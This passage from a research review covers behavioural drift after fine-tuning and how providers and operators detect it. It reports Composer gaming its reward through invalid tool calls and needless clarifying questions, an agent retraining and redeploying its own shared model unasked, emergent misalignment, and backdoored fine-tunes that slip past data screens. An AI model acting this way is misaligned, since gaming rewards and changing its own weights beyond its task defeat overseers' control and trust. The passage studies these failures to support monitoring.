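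The kind of training data strongly affects how much a model's refusals weaken. In Cao and colleagues' main experiments, the general instruction dataset Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs that used it, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A plausible reason for Alpaca's effect is that general instruction data show the assistant starting to help with every request, a tendency the model must override to refuse. The OLMo result suggests that the type of data alone is not a reliable guide to the effect. Removing unusual examples would not help either, since Guo and colleagues found comparable damage from random samples and from samples chosen because they conflicted least with safety training.

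Repeating the same fine-tuning job can produce a model that behaves differently. When Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. An operator who repeats last month's fine-tuning on the same data therefore has to test the resulting model again.

The damage also comes early. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had risen 9 points after 25 of the 200 training steps, out of a final rise of 22 points. Under a fourth-power law, the rise by then would have been less than a hundredth of a point. The law describes a mathematical measure of alignment, not a count of refusals, but the mismatch is large, and keeping a fine-tuning job short does not guarantee safety.

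If the model still recognises harm, repair should be easy, and Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50%. Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data was less effective. With 500 examples, the share of harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the share before fine-tuning. Because repairs can be incomplete, developers need to run the same tests again afterwards.

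### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant gave users insecure code they hadn't asked for, without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Unlike a model with weaker refusals, which does harm when a user asks for it, this one gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

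Their training data were bad, unlike Alpaca, but an operator could assemble similar data by accident, for instance by training on an old code base full of security holes. How much this should worry the operator depends on how often the effect appears, and the early figures were unreliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

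Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, training each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of their runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two runs. The misalignment mostly appeared late, after the model had learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The researchers could not access earlier checkpoints through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

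Early stopping has limits. When the researchers trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all twelve models became misaligned so early that stopping in time would have meant a larger loss of performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules and found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. Early stopping can still work despite this finding if the last stretch of training improves the fit but hardly changes the task score. In that case, an operator who watches only the training loss will train past the safe stopping point.

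Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give a different picture of which models resist. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. Their score for each behavior is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ the share after. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because the model has used up half of the room that was left. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

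| Model | Average over eight behaviors | Deception alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The choice of training data and questions explains much of the disagreement. Model size explains little, although every model in the table is far below the 200 billion weights at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. With insecure code and Betley's eight questions, these models averaged a misalignment rate of zero, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. They misbehaved with other training data and more specific questions, so the size threshold is probably specific to insecure code. It is still unclear whether large models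 are more vulnerable in general, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models also deteriorated more after the medical training.

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least on average, but this is weak evidence that newer models are safer to fine-tune. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 changed less because of its unusual architecture, since their method reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma 4 had a low average but a large shift in deception. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset.

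Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20. For a monitor, this means a single misalignment score can stay level while deception rises and another behavior falls.

A model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. None of the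 model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on up to 10,000 good examples did not remove the problem either.

A fixed set of probes will miss this unless some of them imitate the operator's own data. The original developer often can't write such probes because it hasn't seen those data. Zhang and colleagues could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions would later draw misaligned answers. A developer could partly solve the problem by using that method to choose probes in advance, although nobody has shown that it would find triggers as specific as a fishing trip.

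### Learning from live users

In all these experiments, researchers chose the training data beforehand, but a product that learns from its users gets new data all day. What it learns depends on how a formula scores their reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has been unusually open about how this works and how it goes wrong.

It began with Tab, its tool for predicting a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the tool shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

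0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The three numbers produce this rule without anyone writing it into the program, and they will also produce any other behavior they happen to favour.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version to collect the next batch. This creates steady pressure to keep the cycles of training and release short.

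Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version and records how users respond to its work. It condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then checks the updated model for significant regressions with a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Any safety test that takes longer than this cycle must either slow it down or run outside it.

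In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, the loop raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response delay by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or error margins with these figures, none of which measures safety.

The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or access the terminal. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A model can learn this without planning to. If training makes failed attempts less likely but never discourages invalid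 calls, those calls become a growing share of what the model does on such tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed it.

In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so no single one would have looked wrong. But nothing in the reward discouraged the habit, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught this by monitoring that share over time, then changed the reward function to stabilise it.

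Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in training on live users than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code complain. The researchers regard each attempted hack as a bug report. This is a fair argument for failures that users notice and dislike. It doesn't cover failures that users don't complain about, such as working code with a security hole or an answer that pleases the user but harms someone else. Barez's worry about refusals is another example.

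Cursor's plans would make monitoring harder. The company expects agents to work on longer tasks with less frequent user feedback, and it is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each version would be adapted separately and could develop its own hacks.

Cursor was able to catch the drop in edits because it held the logs, the weights and the reward function. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that trained the underlying model, was not running the loop. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's open model, Kimi K2.5, further on code and with large-scale reinforcement learning, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Composer 2.5 started from the same model. When reports of Composer 2's origin appeared in March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). In it, Moonshot credits Cursor with the further training,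 which ran on Fireworks AI's platform, and mentions no part of its own in that training. Unless the commercial agreement provides for more, Moonshot can examine Composer only by sending it requests, as any other customer can. It might have noticed Composer asking more questions, but it could not have seen the reward that caused the change.

### Agents that retrain their own model

People decided that Composer should keep learning, but *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes updates that nobody requested. In the experiments, the same open-weights model powered both an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. At first, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving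 incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly.

The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. The instructions had not mentioned training, changing weights or replacing the model. In further experiments, a model updated this way could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and self-modification also removed a refusal the model had learned. Every service and agent that used the shared model inherited these changes.

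Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy a new model, so the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had such access and less often when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Many operators could remove most of the risk by denying maintenance agents permission to replace the model. Irregular also wants a separate evaluation and approval for any model an agent has trained.

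A simple comparison of the weights before and after would have revealed that the model had changed, though it could not detect changes to a memory store. But somebody would have needed a reason to compare them. The operator had asked for a software repair, and a test of the repaired application would have covered its query language, not the refusals of every other service running on the same model.

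## Checks at the fine-tuning service

When an operator uses a provider's fine-tuning service, it uploads its training file, the provider's machines do the training, and every later request to the adapted copy passes through the provider's servers. The provider can therefore check the data before training, test the finished model before release, and monitor its outputs in use. An operator that fine-tunes a model on its own machines can keep every step private.

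Checking the training data stops a bad job before anyone pays for training, but ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals even when it contains no bad examples. Testing the finished model measures its behavior directly, though only on the questions in the test. Monitoring outputs covers what people actually ask, but it starts only after the fine-tuned model is in use.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft check

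OpenAI's moderation system screens the training file and rejects it if too many examples violate the company's usage policies. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests the model after training, including hate, threats, instructions for illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible.

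All 13 categories concern harmful content. None covers sycophancy, deception or cheating on tasks, so a model could drift far in those respects and still pass.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks the company runs when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Before training, Microsoft checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if the content exceeds a set severity. After training, an automated evaluation holds simulated conversations with the model and rates its answers on the same four subjects. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge them for jobs it blocks.

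Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer. It doesn't store the training data for this purpose, and the only result it keeps is whether the model is deployable. Microsoft also states that customers' prompts, outputs and training data are not available to OpenAI or to the other developers whose models it sells this way. The original developer therefore can't inspect a copy adapted on Azure or the data used to train it, and has to rely on Microsoft's checks.

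Customers can also limit output monitoring. Under an early 2025 version of Microsoft's privacy terms, approved customers could have abuse monitoring turned off. Microsoft then stored none of their prompts or answers, so its staff had nothing to review. On OpenAI's own service, the Responses interface stores a model's answers for 30 days by default.

Some customers say the data checks block harmless jobs. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and several related models, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer had run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. In another post, a user objects to spending time and money on a dataset only to have OpenAI block it a month later.

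Outsiders can't confirm that these files were clean, and a few forum posts aren't enough to estimate how often such errors happen. Without an explanation, a customer doesn't know which examples caused the problem and can't fix them. But a provider that named the exact examples would also show people with bad intentions how to get past the filter.

### The limits of screening data

Two findings from late 2026 weaken the case for relying on data checks. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set but create a backdoor in another, meaning a hidden behavior that only a certain trigger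 sets off.

A provider could instead try to predict what the data would do to a particular model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this skill with over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given misbehavior more than harmless fine-tuning does.

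Leading models made poor forecasts when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability that the misbehavior would increase. The researchers scored 17 models by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehavior increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Their own method scored 0.80. It combines four numbers, all available before training:

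*p* = σ(*w*₀ + *w*₁α + *w*₂γ + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*)

Here α is how often this misbehavior appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. An AI agent inspects the dataset and writes a report. A language model then uses the report to score γ, how consistently the data push towards this misbehavior. *B* is the highest γ across all the misbehaviors, and *b* is how often the model already misbehaves this way. The weights *w* come from past runs, and σ turns the total into a probability. In practice, the forecast depends mostly on *B*.

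On a test set where half the cases went wrong, the method was right 69.7% of the time. That is useful for choosing which jobs to examine more closely, but an operator could reasonably object if a provider blocked jobs on that basis.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The conversations came from UltraChat, a public training set. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the cleaned data showed a smaller increase in misalignment than models trained on the full set. The benefit was unclear when an automated auditor held open-ended conversations with one of the models, GPT-4.1. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, so the method may work differently on large commercial jobs.

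### An agent that audits the whole job

A provider doesn't have to judge the data and the model separately. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave a language model access to both and asked it to investigate each job as a human auditor might. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4. It could use these tools:

- reading single examples from the training file
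- getting a summary of the whole file, written by another model
- putting the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model
- running a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- running that test in a tailored form, for instance with an instruction copied from the training data
- writing and running Python code

It used them in any order for as long as it liked, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

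The researchers assembled eight harmful fine-tunes from earlier research. Two removed the model's refusals when a particular instruction was present, and two taught the model to exchange harmful messages in code. Two trained the model on insecure programs, one of them with a hidden trigger. One hid a little bad data in a large harmless set, and one used innocuous-looking output from a misaligned model. For comparison, the researchers used five harmless fine-tunes, trained on the Alpaca instructions, ordinary helpful answers, protein questions, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and the whole study included more than 1,400 audits.

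OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. In the one with hidden bad data, it flagged only examples from the harmless part.

The standard test also missed much of the harm. Several of the harmful models looked fairly safe until someone phrased a request in the way they had been trained to respond to. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the code they used and asked a harmful question in it. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer. The agent needed both the training data and the models to do this.

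The table shows the percentage of audits of harmful fine-tunes that the auditor flagged, at three rates of false alarms on harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questions to both models only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
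| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Data, questions and tailored test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Data, questions, tailored test and summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The training data were the most useful single kind of access. Without them, questioning the models was almost useless because the auditor didn't know what to ask. Adding a test raised detection further, and the summary helped the auditor find the small amount of bad data hidden in a large file.

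The best result at a 1% false alarm rate, 56.2%, is less reliable than it looks because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. With all the tools, one harmless audit scored 9 out of 10. If the provider accepts that false alarm and flags every score of 9 or higher, it catches 56.2% of the harmful audits, but if it allows no false alarms, it catches only 6.2%. The row above also shows how much one audit can matter. Without Python, detection at a 1% false alarm rate drops to 4.2%, yet at 5% the two rows are nearly equal. The 5% column is therefore a better guide to what each tool adds. In that column, every combination of data, questions and at least one further tool caught between 51% and 60% of the harmful audits.

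Repeating the audit made it more reliable. Egler and colleagues had another agent read the results of ten audits, investigate for itself and give a final score. Using only the data and questions, this agent caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with these tools cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten or eleven audits would add about a tenth to the price.

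Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, so an auditor built on a newer model would probably do better, though people who write harmful datasets have newer models too. Providers also hold the model's weights, which this auditor never used. One way to use them is through introspection adapters, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in April 2026, which train a model to report the behaviors it learned during fine-tuning.

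The study was designed to catch attackers, so when the auditor gave a model a high score but nobody had meant any harm, the researchers had to count it as a false alarm, even if the model's refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning on Alpaca does weaken refusals, and the Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. A provider looking for behavioral drift would want to know about these cases. It would need to judge separately how far the model's behavior has moved and whether the customer intended it.

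### Ten harmful jobs among 10,000

Harmful jobs are presumably rare, and this limits how much a provider can conclude from an alarm. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the auditor flags 5 or 6 of the 10 and misses the rest. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. The share of alarms that are correct is

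(10 × 0.562) / (10 × 0.562 + 9,990 × 0.01) ≈ 5.3%

So about one alarm in 19 is correct. If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away 18 innocent customers for each harmful one. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would catch 6 of the 10 harmful jobs but also flag 500 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 84 would be correct.

The audit looks more useful if people review the jobs it flags. It narrows 10,000 jobs to about 106, which a small team could examine in a few weeks at an hour per job. The review would still miss the four or five harmful jobs that the auditor didn't flag.

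The true number of false alarms could be very different. One mistake in 100 audits is compatible with a real rate from nearly zero to about 5%, which for 10,000 jobs means between a handful of false alarms and more than 500. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models, and real customers submit a much wider variety. The detection rate is also uncertain because it is an average over eight kinds of harmful job. The auditor caught some kinds far more often than others, and real attackers would favour whichever kind got through.

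### Small changes over many jobs

An operator that fine-tunes every month through OpenAI's service can start each new job from a previously fine-tuned model instead of the released one. Egler and colleagues' auditor compares the result of a job with the model it started from, on the assumption that the starting model is harmless. That assumption is reasonable for the first job, but the second may start from a model the operator has already fine-tuned.

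Let *r*₀ be the share of harmful requests that the released model carries out, and *r*ₖ the share after job *k*. A provider that checks each job against its own starting point asks whether *r*ₖ − *r*ₖ₋₁ is below some tolerance τ. After *n* jobs, the total change is

*r*ₙ − *r*₀ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + … + (*r*ₙ − *r*ₙ₋₁)

Every term can be below τ while the total approaches *n*τ. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and each monthly job adds 3, all twelve jobs in a year pass and the rate ends up 36 points higher. A much smaller tolerance isn't practical, since a new random seed alone can shift compliance by that much, as Cao and colleagues found.

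A fixed threshold for the finished model, such as OpenAI's, avoids part of this problem because it applies to the total change, not just the latest one. But it gives no warning when a model gets worse but still passes, and it doesn't cover behaviors outside the 13 categories.

Microsoft's privacy rules make a slow decline harder to notice. The service keeps only the verdict, so a model that barely passed has the same record as one that passed easily. Keeping the score for each category would show the trend without storing the customer's text, although a customer might consider even those scores confidential.

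### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning. According to its published timeline, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs. The remaining customers lose it on January 6, 2027.

Fine-tuned models keep working only until OpenAI retires the models they came from. OpenAI's guide lists three models for supervised fine-tuning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The first two shut down on January 14, 2027, and Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 nano among the models due to shut down in October. A customer who fine-tunes a model on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

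Some of these customers will probably stop fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the GPT-4.1 models, and a newer model may follow written instructions well enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary. Any later drift would then come from prompts, memory and tools, while the weights would be ones OpenAI has tested. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) instead makes a case for fine-tuning to businesses, arguing that nothing else changes the behavior of the model itself.

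Customers who still want to change a model's weights can go to another provider. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of both OpenAI's models and open ones through its Foundry platform. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 was generally available, though with restricted access. Thinking Machines sells training for open models through a service called Tinker, which Chen and colleagues used for one of their forecasters. Cursor trained Composer on Fireworks AI's platform.

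The closure therefore gives operators a reason to move to open weights but doesn't force them to, and it is not yet known how many will. Even with an open model, if the operator rents the training, the host still receives the data and runs the finished model. The host could therefore carry out every check described here, though it may not do so. Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so the evaluation may not cover the open models on the same platform.

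When an operator downloads the weights and trains on its own machines, no provider checks the fine-tuning. The operator could still audit itself, since Egler and colleagues have released their auditing agent, and the operator has the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning that the agent needs. But the operator would also decide whether to run the audit, who sees the score, and whether a bad score stops the release.

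## Telling drift from noise

An operator auditing its own adapted copy and a developer that can only send requests to someone else's both compare how often the baseline did something harmful with how often the copy does it now. These rates will rarely be equal, even if nothing has changed. Models choose their words partly at random, and a different set of questions would have produced different rates. Most testers also use a language model as an AI judge to label each answer, and the judge makes mistakes.

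### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and its developer wants to notice a rise to 4%. The size of the test depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of an alarm when the change is real, usually 80%. The number of answers needed from each version is then roughly

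*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, *n* is about 1,140. A test with 100 requests would be far too small. It would typically yield two harmful answers before and four after, and an unchanged model produces an increase at least that large about one time in five.

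The rarer a behavior is, the more replies it takes to detect a change in its rate. Published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies from each version of a model.

These figures assume independent answers. If a tester writes several paraphrases of each question, a model that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. In Kaplan's data this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of answers needed from 1,140 to about 3,400. Sampling many answers to a few questions has the same weakness. Betley's original test of emergent misalignment had eight questions, and so only eight independent units, however many answers the researchers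 collected.

Judge errors can cost even more. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a judge by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers it flags by mistake. The failure rate it reports is

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

If a judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, a true rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4% shows up as a rise in flagged answers from 6.5% to 8%. The gap is smaller, and both rates are noisier because they are further from zero. The formula for *n* then gives about 4,700 answers per version, four times as many as with a perfect judge.

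Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small set of answers, estimating the judge's two error rates from those labels, and adding the uncertainty of those estimates to the test. They aim to certify that one model's failure rate is below a limit, which is hard when failures are rare. If people have labelled 100 answers as harmless and the judge wrongly flagged five of them, the estimated false positive rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. That standard error is larger than the rise from 2% to 4%, and having the judge score more answers doesn't reduce it.

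Comparing two versions is easier because the false positive rate appears in both observed rates and drops out of the difference. Kaplan therefore argues that a drift test doesn't need a judge more capable than the model it scores, as long as the judge makes the same errors before and after. That condition can fail because fine-tuning often changes a model's style as well as its behavior, and a judge biased against the new style would report drift where there is none.

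### An instrument with a stated precision

Kaplan's test has three batteries. The first two contain 30 underlying questions each, called stems, and another model wrote six paraphrases of each stem to serve as probes. The first battery tests whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require, which Kaplan calls self-interest. The second tests whether the model accepts human oversight, such as being stopped by its operator. The third contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, without paraphrases. A classifier built on Llama-3.3-70B labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points.

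Kaplan pairs the two versions' answers to each probe, so that questions any model would answer poorly don't distort the comparison. To estimate the margin of error, he resamples whole stems 10,000 times, which keeps six paraphrases of one stem from counting as six independent pieces of evidence.

He then measures the noise by having every version of the model answer every probe twice. Both samples come from the same version, so any gap between them is noise. Across 40 versions, the gap on self-interest was typically about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for two of the 40, as expected by chance.

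To test whether the instrument responds to real drift, Kaplan induced drift in known amounts. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all. He used the version trained only on correct answers as the reference, because fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are harmless.

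The smallest drift the test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the same 1.96 and 0.84. On self-interest, that was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers vary more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many stems. On the harmful-request battery, the smallest detectable drift is 11 to 23 points, so a model could start complying with an extra tenth of harmful requests without the battery detecting it.

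When a comparison finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports how large the drift could still be. His equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval of the measured drift. For Llama trained on correct advice, the measured drift from the unmodified model was 2.2 points and the bound was 8.6, so the change was not significant but could still have been a drop of eight points.

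Averages can also conceal drift. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behavior, fully harmful training changed the overall aligned rate by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the rate for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. OpenAI's separate thresholds for each category of harm are better suited to catching this kind of drift than any single safety score.

Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies, and only 2% to 16% came from the classifier. Kaplan concludes that asking more questions improves precision more than using a better classifier. But he measured the classifier's share by having it score the same replies twice, which detects inconsistent scoring but not errors the classifier repeats. A classifier that misses the same fifth of harmful answers every time would appear to add no noise, but would still shrink a measured rise in harmful answers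 by a fifth. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

The table shows how Qwen changed as the harmful share of its training data grew. Drift is in percentage points relative to the version trained on correct advice. The last column shows how far the model's internal activity moved towards power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement under fully harmful training.

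| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

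With reasoning on, the model passed every self-interest comparison until 90% of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted steadily, although the shift at 25% harmful data is within the noise. The difference is clearest at 75%, where a tester who left reasoning on would have reported a drift of at most about 3 points in either direction, and an operator who then switched reasoning off to save money would have been running a model 30 points less aligned. Llama behaved like Qwen without reasoning, drifting 19 points at 75% and 31 at 100%.

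A small amount of reasoning is enough to reduce the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the model's reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. At 75% harmful, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, which is only a few sentences and usually left the reasoning unfinished. He also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence. The drift was then about 15 points, compared with 23 without filler in that run, though this difference is less certain.

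Fewer than 2% of replies paired misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so that pattern doesn't explain the result either. Kaplan considers three other explanations. First, the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. This would be easy to test by adding reasoning to the examples, which Kaplan has not yet done. Second, reasoning before answering may allow the original safety training to take effect again. Third, reasoning raises every version's score towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences to show, but this can't account for much of a 30-point gap.

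It is unclear how far the result extends. Both models are small, with 8 to 9 billion weights, and the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning on medical and financial advice, not from months of use. Most doses had only one training run, so the jump at 90% rests on single runs, though those at 95% and 99% agree with it. Readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between rented servers, as much as the smallest drift the test is reported to detect. Kaplan reviewed the stems himself, and people checked only 20 of the classifier's labels on the main sample. Still, the gap between the two settings at 75% is about ten times the variation between servers, and it appears in medical answers as well as in self-interest. Testing with reasoning both on and off at most doubles the work, which seems acceptable.

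Kaplan compares against a model trained on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. That reference suits his question better than a monitor's, because training on correct advice can also change a model's behavior. With reasoning off, it cut Qwen's refusals of harmful requests by 31 points. Kaplan's comparison doesn't show that loss because both versions have it. Someone who wants to know whether a copy still behaves like the tested release needs to compare it with the release itself.

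### False alarms across many copies
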